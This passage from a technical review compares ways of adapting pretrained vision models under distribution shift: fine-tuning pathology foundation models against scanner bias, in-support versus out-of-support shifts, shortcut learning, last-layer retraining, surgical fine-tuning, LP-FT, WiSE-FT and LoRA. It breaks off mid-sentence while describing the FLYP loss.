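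If the frozen features contain a harmful signature, an obvious remedy is to change the encoder. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten pathology models. The average robustness index over PathoROB's three test datasets rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every model improved.

The gains were largest on the dataset of lymph node images from breast cancer patients at five Dutch centres. The original Phikon-v2 model scored 0.019, meaning that 98% of the neighbours counted by the score had the wrong class and came from the same centre. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.702. The older Phikon model improved much less, from 0.011 to only 0.244.

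Filiot and colleagues also grouped Phikon-v2's features with a standard clustering algorithm and compared the clusters with the labels for medical centre and tumour status. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 when two groupings agree no more than by chance and 1 when they are identical. Fine-tuning lowered the index for medical centre from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised it for tumour status from 0.00 to 0.67. The features became less sensitive to these five centres even though the fine-tuning data included none of them.

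The scanner seems to have driven much of the original pattern. Three of the five centres used the same scanner model, and their images formed a single cluster. The other two centres each had their own scanner, and each formed a separate cluster. These features may therefore encode something more specific than the hospital, such as its scanner.

The preprint has no methods section and describes the training procedure only as light and label-free. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) lists the training objective, the data, the choice of trainable weights and the settings as still missing in September 2026. It is therefore unclear whether Filiot and colleagues trained all the weights. All four authors work at Waiv, a company that has released two of the ten fine-tuned models. Outsiders can test those two but can't repeat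 the procedure.

### Did the changed features classify better?

A higher robustness index means that neighbours are arranged differently, which does not necessarily improve diagnoses. Filiot and colleagues therefore ran three broader benchmarks, using small predictors on frozen features. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene expression rose from 0.398 to 0.411. The average score on slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations or survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6.

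The third benchmark, THUNDER, ranks models on six tasks, and the average sum of ranks improved from 62 to 49. About 60% of that improvement came from one task, resistance to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image meant to fool a classifier. On the linear-probing task, the average over the ten models barely changed, from 83.2 to 83.3, even though the features became much less dependent on the site.

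That isn't a contradiction, because a classifier can rely on the site signature without losing accuracy when the test set comes from the same sites as the training set. A gain would appear on images from a new hospital. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness index does not directly measure how well performance on a task such as biomarker prediction holds up under a shift, so their strongest result is about the features, not OOD accuracy.

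They also consider fixing the problem without changing the encoder. In one model, H-Optimus-0, changing the scanner seemed to shift the final features by a nearly constant amount, which one might subtract. They argue against this using a retrieval test, in which the model must find the same patch of tissue scanned on another machine. The fine-tuned network reached a given retrieval quality about eight layers earlier than the original and ended with a higher mean average precision, about 0.99 against 0.91. This shows that fine-tuning changed the network's intermediate layers, but it is weaker evidence that subtraction would fail, because the test did not include the original features with the shift subtracted.

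Kömen and colleagues tested such corrections and found that using more robust models and correcting the features afterwards considerably reduced diagnostic errors but did not eliminate them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports the same result for combining stain colour normalization with feature correction. Correcting frozen features is therefore a serious, though imperfect, alternative to fine-tuning.

### Low-rank adapters reach about the same index

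*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* also describes a full training recipe called SPECTRA. It uses PLISM, a public dataset of 46 kinds of human tissue. The makers of PLISM stained thin neighbouring slices in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners. The resulting 91 slide images are aligned, so each location appears under every combination of stain and scanner.

At each step, SPECTRA takes 900 locations under two conditions, for instance two scanners. For a tile i under condition a, the network has to pick out the matching tile among all 900 under condition b. Leaving aside some extra weights on the competing tiles, the loss for that tile is

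−log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ]

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between tile i under a and tile j under b, and τ = 0.07 sets how sharply the loss separates them. All 900 candidates share one scanner and one stain, so recognizing the scanner doesn't help. Only the tissue does. The loss uses no diagnostic labels.

SPECTRA trains only LoRA adapters, which amount to less than 5% of the original weights, so it is a preserving method. Yet it changes the index about as much as Waiv's procedure does on the five models that both studies used.

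| Model | Original index | After Waiv's fine-tuning | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The SPECTRA figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training. Even so, the objective seems to matter more than the number of weights trained. Nobody has shown that training all the weights would do better, and the SPECTRA study lists that comparison as untested. Every selected version came from the first 200 training steps, so a small, early change was enough.

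SPECTRA improved average gene-expression prediction and slide-level classification for all seven models, though one gene-expression gain was within the variation between runs. The clearest loss was on TCGA-uniform, which tests how well models recognize cancer types in images from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Scores fell in 20 of 21 combinations of model and classifier, by an average of 5 points.

The ID score may have fallen because the model lost a shortcut. Each source code in the atlas stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that encodes the source can use it to identify the cancer. This shortcut would fail on data from elsewhere, so losing it would be progress despite the lower ID score. The model may also have lost real biological information, since neighbouring slices of tissue are not identical and training a network to treat them as equal could erase real differences.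 The experiments can't separate these explanations.

### What one hospital's labels can teach

Both recipes train for invariance to the scanner and stain, then freeze the new features and put small predictors on top. Their results show that the original features were not the best ones to preserve. That doesn't mean a hospital should fine-tune the encoder on its own labelled slides, because those slides lack the matched scans that SPECTRA uses to learn what to ignore.

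Other researchers pursue the same invariance with the encoder frozen. Filiot and colleagues place *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) in this group, along with ScanGen, which trains a small network between the encoder and the classifier. ScanGen learns to predict a mutation from lung cancer samples scanned on six machines, while making the features of the same sample from different scanners more similar. Such a network can discard scanner signatures in the encoder's features, but changing the encoder should have an advantage when the encoder has lost tissue information, because the network can't restore it.

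Training on varied slides may provide some of the benefit of a special objective. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) tested seven models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. The foundation models were fairly robust, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. This is evidence against the assumption that a site signature always ruins a classifier. It also fits the small example above, in which the layer relies on the site only when doing so helps predict the training labels.

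*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026) provides a useful comparison for separating these influences, with frozen pathology models, a frozen ImageNet model of matching architecture, and an invariance objective that can be added to any of them. Adding full fine-tuning on the same labels, and testing at a hospital that supplied none of those labels, would address the claim directly. Common benchmarks omit full fine-tuning. For example, Bioptimus, which develops the H-Optimus models, compares pathology models on Camelyon17 and other tile-level tasks by linear probing. This ranks their frozen features but can't show which models would improve with full fine-tuning.

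## Does the kind of shift decide which method wins?

A new hospital can differ from the training hospitals in two ways. Its scanner may produce images unlike any in the training data, or its images may look familiar but come from a scanner that was associated with tumours in the training data and is now associated with healthy tissue. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining helps with the first kind of change but not the second. If they are right, the kind of shift may indicate when pretrained features are worth preserving.

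### What the starting weights can affect

The argument starts from logistic regression, in which a model with weights w predicts a label y of +1 or −1 from an input x. The training inputs fill only part of the input space, a subspace W_ref. Gradient descent lowers the loss

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

from starting weights w_init, which may be random or come from pretraining. Theorem 4.1 states that, with a suitable learning rate, training ends at

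ŵ = w\*_ref + proj(w_init),

where w\*_ref depends only on the training data and proj(w_init) is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to W_ref.

The proof has two main steps. First, as in the two-layer linear model, training changes nothing in the directions perpendicular to the training inputs. Second, the loss is strictly convex inside W_ref, so every starting point leads to the same minimum. The theorem assumes a minimum exists. This excludes data that a linear model can separate perfectly, because the weights would grow forever on such data.

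Suppose all the training inputs lie on the x₁ axis. Training brings the weight on x₁ to the same value wherever it starts, but leaves the weight on x₂ at its pretrained value. The prediction for (3, 0) is therefore the same from every starting point, while the prediction for (0, 3) depends entirely on pretraining.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. A shift is in-support if every test input could reasonably have come from the training distribution. For example, 90% of the cats in the training photographs might be indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, with the proportions reversed at test time. A shift is out-of-support if some test inputs could not reasonably have come from the training distribution, as when a model trained on daytime photographs must classify nighttime ones.

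### Testing the distinction on ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues built two shifts of each kind by altering ImageNet. They tinted images by mixing a fixed colour into each pixel at a weight of 25%.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour specific to their class, half a random colour | Random colours | In-support |
| Label frequency | 500 classes common, 500 rare | Frequencies reversed | In-support |
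| Unseen tint | No tint | Random colours | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

The experiment adapted two pretrained transformers, one of them CLIP, and compared them with the same architecture trained from scratch. The pretrained models had substantial effective robustness under the two out-of-support shifts and close to none under the two in-support shifts. This held for full fine-tuning, LP-FT, and full fine-tuning starting from CLIP's zero-shot classifier.

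Natural shifts usually mix the two kinds, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues split three of them image by image. They trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those in the shifted dataset, and used it to estimate the ratio of each image's probability under ImageNet to its probability under the shifted dataset. They counted images with a ratio below 0.2 as out-of-support. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support images than on the in-support ones, even after the researchers adjusted for image difficulty. But the in-support groups contained only 162 of about 51,000 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions.

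On ImageNetV2, however, pretrained models had little effective robustness on either part, and the best of the 55 gained only 1.8 points. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that extrapolation is not the main difficulty there because the whole dataset closely resembles ImageNet.

### From pretraining to preservation

These experiments compare pretraining with training from scratch, so any conclusion about freezing and fine-tuning is an inference, and the theorem alone doesn't support it. In logistic regression, full training already leaves the weights outside W_ref unchanged, so freezing them would make no difference. Full fine-tuning can do damage outside W_ref only in a model with at least two layers, such as the one Kumar and colleagues analysed, where changing the output layer affects every direction.

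The inference is that under an out-of-support shift, the training data don't determine how the model should treat the new inputs, so it has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. A preserving method keeps more of that, which helps if the pretrained features suit the new inputs. Under an in-support shift, the training data already cover the test inputs, so the model has less to gain from pretraining, and a frozen network still does worse if it lacks a feature the task needs.

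The ImageNet results of Kumar and colleagues fit this. Full fine-tuning did better than the probe on ImageNetV2, where pretraining adds little robustness, and did worse on sketches and renditions, where it adds more. But preserving pretrained features helps on out-of-support inputs only if what the network learned in pretraining applies well to them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Salman and colleagues in which a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 remained highly sensitive to tennis balls, an ImageNet class that CIFAR-10 lacks, while a network trained from scratch did not show this sensitivity. If tennis balls began to appear in the test images, the pretrained network would be less robust than the one trained from scratch.

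The in-support half of the inference is weaker because it assumes that training runs until the data determine the predictions. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP only lightly, with a low learning rate or few epochs, it kept substantial effective robustness even under the spurious tint. But it was less accurate on both the training and test distributions, so they considered such settings impractical. Still, a model that fine-tuning barely changes can avoid learning a bias in the training data, and a frozen network might do the same while losing less accuracy.

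### When fine-tuning learns a shortcut

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, tested frozen features on data with a strong shortcut. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones predict the label as well or better. The researchers joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit matched to its class, such as a 2 for birds. The picture always determined the correct label, but the digit was much easier to learn.

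In the three training sets, the digit matched the picture in 95%, 99% or 100% of images. The OOD test used pictures from STL with random digits, so the digit matched the picture 10% of the time. All the pretrained models started from the same MoCo-v2 network. The table gives their accuracy on this test.

| Digits matching in training | Probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
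| 95% | 79.1 | 60.2 | 84.2 | 18.2 |
| 99% | 78.6 | 36.3 | 78.1 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 77.0 | 27.0 | 75.5 | 10.6 |

Full fine-tuning trailed the probe by 19 points in the mildest case and by 50 in the most extreme. On STL pictures with matching digits, full fine-tuning did better. With 95% matching in training, it scored 98.1% and the probe scored 91.6%. A test set that kept the shortcut would therefore have made full fine-tuning look like the better choice.

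When Trivedi and colleagues trained the same starting network on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, without the digits, full fine-tuning beat the probe by at least 3.5 points on both STL and CIFAR-10.1. The digit shortcut therefore changed which method won, even though the pretrained network and the source of the pictures stayed the same. Full fine-tuning's lead without the digits is less certain, because Kumar and colleagues had found the probe ahead on STL with the same kind of pretrained network.

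A small calculation shows how full fine-tuning can lose so much. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and one frozen feature, representing the picture, equals y plus noise with variance 0.25. A second feature, representing the digit, equals s plus noise with variance 4, where s matches y in 95% of the training images. The digit signal is faint because it was of little use in pretraining. Least squares gives the picture feature a weight of 0.77 and the digit feature a weight of 0.04. When the digits are random, accuracy is about 97%.

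Now suppose fine-tuning removes the noise from the digit feature and leaves the picture feature unchanged. The weights become 0.43 and 0.51, and the training error falls from 0.19 to 0.11. ID accuracy barely changes, going from 98% to about 97%, but accuracy with random digits drops to 68%. Freezing the features prevents this drop because the digit stays faint. It would not prevent it if pretraining had already made the digit feature strong.

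This mechanism differs from feature distortion. LP-FT, which usually changes the features little, did slightly worse than the probe when 99% or 100% of the digits matched. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that if the probe already reaches a low loss using the simple feature, the second stage may get no gradient toward the complex one. Keeping the features close to their starting point can't correct an output layer that relies on the simple feature. However, LP-FT trailed the probe by only 0.5 and 1.5 points, and Trivedi and colleagues don't report how far the features moved on the digit data.

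They then changed only the probing stage of LP-FT, for instance by training the probe on features perturbed to make its predictions less certain. This raised accuracy with random digits by at least 2 points over ordinary LP-FT. On three real datasets, the modified versions changed the features about as much as ordinary LP-FT did, so any further benefit there probably didn't come from less distortion.

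The digit results also limit the claim that pretraining doesn't help with biased data. With 95% matching digits, every combination of picture class and digit could occur in training, yet the fully fine-tuned network scored 42 points higher than the one trained from scratch. Part of the reason may be that STL pictures are themselves a shift. Cohen-Wang and colleagues saw a weaker benefit from pretraining, some effective robustness, when they gave 90% of the training images a tint specific to their class. They suggest that pretrained models generalize better from a few counterexamples.

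Changing the training data can also remove the shortcut. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, and a CLIP model fully fine-tuned on all of it had very little effective robustness at predicting hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained model on just 64 images of women, half of them copies of the other half with the hair colour edited, and it reached both high accuracy and high effective robustness. Full fine-tuning can therefore avoid a shortcut if someone knows what it is and can remove it from the data.

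### When the frozen features carry the bias

The opposite problem arises when the features already encode something that the classifier should ignore, as with the site signatures in pathology models. A new output layer may be able to ignore it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed training the whole network on the biased data, then discarding the output layer and fitting a new one by logistic regression on a small dataset in which every combination of class and shortcut is equally common.

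On Waterbirds, which shows land and water birds mostly against matching backgrounds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The features evidently already contained the right information. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this with a network that had never seen a bird on a mismatched background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% with the backgrounds included and 94% with the birds on plain grey.

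Features of this kind can still fail. Kirichenko and colleagues paired pictures of cars and trucks with digits, and varied how often the digit matched the picture class. A new output layer could recover the picture class with high accuracy when 99% of the digits matched, but not when all of them did.

The method freezes features that full training on the biased data has already changed, so it doesn't preserve the original pretrained ones. Its success shows that a model can make biased predictions without having biased features. But it also needs extra labeled data without the bias, so a team with only the original training set can't use it.

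In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a network that tends to recognize objects by texture instead of shape. They measured shape bias, the share of images with conflicting shape and texture that a model classifies by shape. The original network scored 21.4%. Training only a new output layer on stylized images, whose original textures have been replaced, raised this to 34.0%, while training the entire network on them gave 81.4%.

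Changing the features to rely more on shape clearly improved OOD accuracy on one shift but barely improved it on another. Training the whole network on a mixture of ordinary and stylized images gave 45.7% accuracy on corrupted photographs, compared with 40.7% for training only a new output layer on the same mixture. On ImageNet-R, the two were almost equal, at 27.6% and 27.2%. The networks trained in full started from scratch, so this is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

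A test on medical images gave more mixed results for last-layer retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive. Nearly half of the benign training images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. For the validation and test sets, Le and colleagues pasted patches into some malignant images to create the group missing from the training data.

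| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Average | 90.1 | 87.4 |

After retraining, the model detected many more of the cancers but also mistook many more benign lesions without a patch for cancer. Accuracy on those lesions fell by over 16 points, making them the worst of the four groups, though the lowest group accuracy still rose from 64% to 78%.

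To see what remained of the shortcut, Le and colleagues mapped where individual features responded in the image. Some responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and the new layer could keep the first kind and drop the second. A third kind responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one. A linear layer can give such a feature more or less weight, but separating its two uses would require a change inside the network. Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate.

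The group accuracies raise another possibility, that the new layer learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. This would be a new shortcut introduced by the balanced data. Before retraining, adding a patch to malignant images barely changed accuracy, although a model that took patches as a sign of a benign lesion should have done worse on them. After retraining, the model was more accurate on images with patches than on those without, in both classes. Neither explanation shows that full fine-tuning would have done better, because Le and colleagues did not test it on the same balanced images.

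### Where in the network the change is needed

The methods compared so far change either all the features or almost none. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, asked which part of the network needs to change. They first trained a network on the original task, then tuned one block of layers on a small labelled sample from the new distribution and froze the rest. Unlike the other comparisons, this one uses labels from the new distribution, which the satellite team would have if it bought some in Africa.

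| Dataset | What changes | Best part to tune | Best part alone | Full fine-tuning | Gradient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Input | First block | 82.8 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | Input | First block | 51.6 | 50.7 | 51.2 |
| Living-17 | Subgroups | Middle block | 93.2 | 92.8 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | Subgroups | Middle block | 81.2 | 79.3 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-10, labels reversed | Output | Last layer | 93.8 | 85.9 | 87.7 |
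| Waterbirds | Output | Last layer | 89.9 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| CelebA | Output | Last layer | 86.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 |

Tuning the right part beat full fine-tuning on all seven, although some of the margins are about the size of the standard errors. On Waterbirds and CelebA, training only a new output layer on frozen features beat training the whole network on the same balanced data, by 1.9 and 4.0 points respectively. The earlier work on last-layer retraining did not include this comparison.

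Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer network that computes v·φ(Bx), where φ sets negative values to zero. Suppose the first layer B uses only the first of two input coordinates, and the shift swaps them. A new B can use the second coordinate instead, but no new v will help if the frozen features no longer contain the needed information. Suppose instead that the inputs stay the same and every label changes sign. If v is positive, no choice of B can make the output negative, but changing the sign of v fixes the problem.

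Full fine-tuning could make either change, but with few examples it may also make others. Theorem 1 in the paper shows that in some cases tuning only the first layer reaches zero error on the new distribution and full fine-tuning never does. Full fine-tuning fails in these cases because it also changes the output layer to fit the few target examples, a problem similar to feature distortion. On corrupted images, the advantage of tuning only the first block shrank with more target data.

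The choice of layers matters a lot on two natural shifts. Lee and colleagues tested these with a CLIP transformer trained on the original task.

| Part tuned | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Embedding (first layer) | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three layers | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three layers | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

On Camelyon17, full fine-tuning beat retraining the last layer, but tuning only the embedding beat both. This fits a change of staining or scanner, which alters the input but not the tissue. On FMoW, tuning the last three layers worked best, perhaps because the shapes and spacing of buildings differ between regions. Retraining FMoW's last layer scored 2 points below full fine-tuning, but its standard deviation over three seeds was 5.5 points, so the difference is not meaningful.

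Finding the best block by trial takes one training run per block. Lee and colleagues' gradient rule needs only one run in total. For each set of weights θ with gradient g, it computes the relative gradient norm

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖.

A gradient of length 2 thus gives a ratio ten times as large in a layer whose weights have length 10 as in one whose weights have length 100. At each epoch, the rule rescales these ratios to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplies each layer's learning rate by its rescaled ratio. Layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights change quickly, and the others hardly change.

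The rule matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but trailed tuning only the best single part by 6 points on the reversed labels and by 4 on CelebA. When Lee and colleagues added noise to one block's weights, the rule gave that block the highest learning rates. The rule uses gradients from labelled examples of the new distribution. Gradients from the original training data would indicate which layers could fit those data better, and these may not be the layers that fail under the shift.

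The table combines these results with the earlier comparisons. In its last three rows, the model has a small labelled sample from the new distribution.

| Kind of shift | What preservation does to it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of image that pretraining covered | Usually helps, because it keeps useful behaviour outside the training data | Fairly strong; direct comparisons on several datasets |
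| New images much like the training images | Protects little, and freezing can leave out a needed feature | Moderate; two small shifts |
| A shortcut stops working, and the pretrained features suit the real task | Helps if it keeps the shortcut feature weak | Large effect, but synthetic images and one pretrained network |
| A shortcut stops working, and the frozen features mix it with the real signal | Limits what a new output layer can repair | Weak; one skin dataset, with no test of full fine-tuning |
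| Corrupted inputs or a new scanner | Helps in the later layers and hurts in the first ones | Moderate; two corruption datasets and one hospital shift |
| New subgroups of the same classes | Helps slightly if a middle block can change | Weak to moderate; two datasets with small gains |
| Changed labels, or a changed link between label and background | Helps if the output layer can change | Moderate; three datasets |

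## Do compromise methods remove the need to choose?

A team that can't tell which kind of shift it will face might use a method between freezing the features and full fine-tuning. Such methods do well when the pretrained features are good, but when the features are poor, the network has to change enough to learn what is missing, and each method limits that change. None of them removes the choice entirely, because each has a setting or a starting point that determines how much the network changes, and the team can't reliably pick the best one using ID data.

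### LP-FT and a probe that fits for the wrong reason

In the two-layer linear model that Kumar and colleagues analysed, each step of fine-tuning changes the feature matrix B in proportion to

v(Y − XBᵀv)ᵀX,

where the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds their correct outputs. The term in brackets is the remaining training error. A linear probe makes this error as small as the frozen features allow, which protects good features in LP-FT's second stage. But the error can also be small because the probe has found a substitute for a missing feature.

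Suppose the task is to predict x₁ + x₂, the pretrained feature responds only to x₁, and x₂ equals 0.3x₁ in every training input. The probe fits the training data with zero error by giving x₁ a weight of 1.3, so the second stage of LP-FT changes nothing and the model never learns to use x₂. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently at test time, with variances of 0.1 and 1, the OOD error is about 1.01.

Full fine-tuning from v = 0 ends with weights of about 1.27 on x₁ and 0.10 on x₂, and an OOD error of about 0.81. It learns a little about x₂ because the features change while the training error is still large. But the correct weight on x₂ is 1, so full fine-tuning helps little when two properties always go together in the training data. Trivedi and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why LP-FT did slightly worse on the pictures with digits.

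LP-FT seems to lose little accuracy on real images when the pretrained features are poor. On FMoW, it was less accurate than full fine-tuning in distribution but not out of distribution. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it trailed in distribution because the pretrained features may not have been good enough.

Goyal and colleagues tested LP-FT on PatchCamelyon, a two-class set of small tissue images on which CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is only 56.5%. With 16 labelled images per class, the linear probe scored 64.4%, LP-FT 69.8% and full fine-tuning 71.6%, but each score had an uncertainty of about 4 to 5 points. With the whole training set, LP-FT scored 89.0% and full fine-tuning 89.1%. These are all in-distribution scores, so they show that LP-FT can learn the task from a poor start but don't show whether it works in a new hospital.

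### How much of the old weights to keep

WiSE-FT mixes the pretrained weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁ as (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, where α is the share of the fine-tuned weights. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 CLIP model on ImageNet and tested α in steps of 0.05. ObjectNet, one of their five OOD test sets, contains photos of everyday objects in varied scenes.

| Test set | Zero-shot (α = 0) | Full fine-tuning (α = 1) | Best α | Accuracy at best α |
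|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 68.3 | 81.3 | 0.65–0.75 | 82.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 70.9 | 0.70 | 73.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.2 | 46.3 | 0.40 | 54.1 |
| ObjectNet | 53.0 | 49.6 | 0.40 | 57.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 | 0.20–0.30 | 80.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 36.7 | 0.25–0.30 | 54.6 |

The best α depends more on the accuracy gap between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models than on zero-shot accuracy itself. Zero-shot accuracy is similar on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, but the zero-shot model is more accurate than the fine-tuned one by 2 points on ImageNet-Sketch and by 13 on ImageNet-A. The best α is lower on ImageNet-A, and the gain over full fine-tuning is 18 points, compared with 8 on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNetV2, where the fine-tuned model is more accurate by 9 points, the best mixture is mostly fine-tuned weights and gains 2.3 points.

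This suggests that WiSE-FT should gain little when the zero-shot model is poor, but the evidence is mixed. With a larger CLIP model, Wortsman and colleagues found that α = 0.5 raised the OOD score on FMoW from 46.0 to 49.5 and on iWildCam from 39.9 to 46.1, though the zero-shot model scored only 23.8 and 15.5, respectively. Goyal and colleagues saw no such gain with the smaller model, and α = 0.5 lost about 24 points on the tissue images of Camelyon17.

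A poor model can still improve an average if its mistakes have small margins. When fine-tuning changes only the output layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the fine-tuned model scores the right class 3 units above the wrong one, and the zero-shot model scores the wrong class 1 unit above the right one. At α = 0.5, the right class still leads by 1. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model tended to have larger margins under shift, while the model with the fine-tuned output layer tended to have larger margins on ImageNet, so each had more influence where it was more accurate. This explanation is only approximate when every layer has changed.

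### Choosing the mixture on ID data

A team without OOD labels has to choose α by ID accuracy, which recovers only part of the possible gain. On ImageNet, ID accuracy peaks around α = 0.70. Average accuracy on the five shifts is 60.6% there, compared with 53.8% for full fine-tuning and the 63.5% reached at α = 0.40. On ImageNet-A, the mixture chosen this way scores 47.4%, which is lower than the model scores without fine-tuning.

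ID accuracy also changes very little over a wide range of mixtures. It is 82.1% at both α = 0.55 and α = 0.90, while average OOD accuracy falls from 62.6% to 56.6%. ID accuracy depends on how useful the pretrained weights are for images like the training images, and the weights may be much more or much less useful for shifted images.

The same problem can arise with poor features. When the larger CLIP model gained 3.5 points OOD on FMoW at α = 0.5, its ID accuracy fell from 73.3% to 73.0%. A team choosing between that mixture and plain fine-tuning by ID accuracy would have rejected the mixture. On Camelyon17, however, choosing by ID validation accuracy correctly led to plain fine-tuning. So ID data can show that the old weights are useless for the task, but it is less reliable for deciding how much of them to keep.

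Some training recipes mix in the pretrained weights without a separate step. Engineers often keep a running average of the weights, μₜ = βμₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ, and use it as the final model. If the average starts at the pretrained weights, they still make up a share β^T of it after T steps, which is about 37% for β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps. Wortsman and colleagues show that this is equivalent to applying WiSE-FT, with α = 1 − β^T, to a running average that leaves out the starting weights. The decay rate β must therefore be chosen as carefully as α when the pretrained features are poor.

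### What penalties and adapters leave unlearned

With the penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖², moving the weights away from θ₀ lowers the total loss only if it reduces the training loss by more than it increases the penalty. A low-rank adapter doesn't penalize large changes, but its rank limits how many independent changes it can make to a layer.

A one-layer model with two outputs shows how a penalty and a rank-one adapter differ. Each output depends on a different feature with a correct weight of 1, but the pretrained weight on both features is 0. The features are independent, and their variances in the training data are 1 and 0.1. If the labels have no noise and training converges, a penalty of strength λ gives a feature of variance s the weight s/(s + λ). A rank-one adapter can add only one of the two features, and it adds the one with variance 1 because that reduces the training loss more.

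| Method | Weight on the feature with variance 1 | Weight on the feature with variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 0 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| Rank-one adapter | 1 | 0 |

The penalty and the adapter both do worst on the feature that varies least in training, whose absence is also the hardest to notice. With the adapter, the missing second feature adds 0.1 to the ID error, but it adds 1.0 to the OOD error if its variance rises to 1 under the shift. A rank-two adapter would solve the problem in this example, but in a real network nobody knows in advance how many new features the task needs.

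These limits can also help when the rarely varying feature is noise or a shortcut, because the restricted methods then learn less of it and will probably do better OOD.

Most tests of the weight penalty on CLIP have had unfavourable or neutral results. On ImageNet, Wortsman and colleagues found no penalty strength that matched WiSE-FT's best combinations of ID and OOD accuracy. Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT did better than explicit regularization on Living-17. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments on FMoW and iWildCam, the penalty gave almost the same scores as full fine-tuning, so at the strength they used, it gave little protection and did not prevent the network from learning the task.

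Much of the evidence on adapters concerns accuracy on the target task, not accuracy under distribution shift. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for training language models on programming and mathematics. In common low-rank settings, LoRA learned the new material less well but kept more of the model's earlier abilities. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times that of typical adapters, which is consistent with low rank limiting what LoRA learned.

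In 2025, Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab reported more favourable results in *LoRA Without Regret*. LoRA could match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if the adapters covered all the layers, but it fell behind when the data exceeded the adapters' capacity. Neither work measured accuracy on the trained task after its inputs had shifted. The 2026 AdapterTune comparisons on images are also in-distribution results.

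The satellite study did measure OOD performance, and LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on new regions. But its encoders were pretrained for Earth observation, so it doesn't test whether an adapter can make up for poor pretrained features.

### Changing every weight without the usual damage

Goyal and colleagues' method, FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"), places no limit on how far the weights can move. It trains more of them than ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP does, because it updates the text encoder as well as the image encoder. It differs from ordinary fine-tuning mainly in its loss.

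FLYP turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a zebra", and continues CLIP's pretraining on the resulting pairs. For a batch of B images and captions, let s_ij be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j. The loss is

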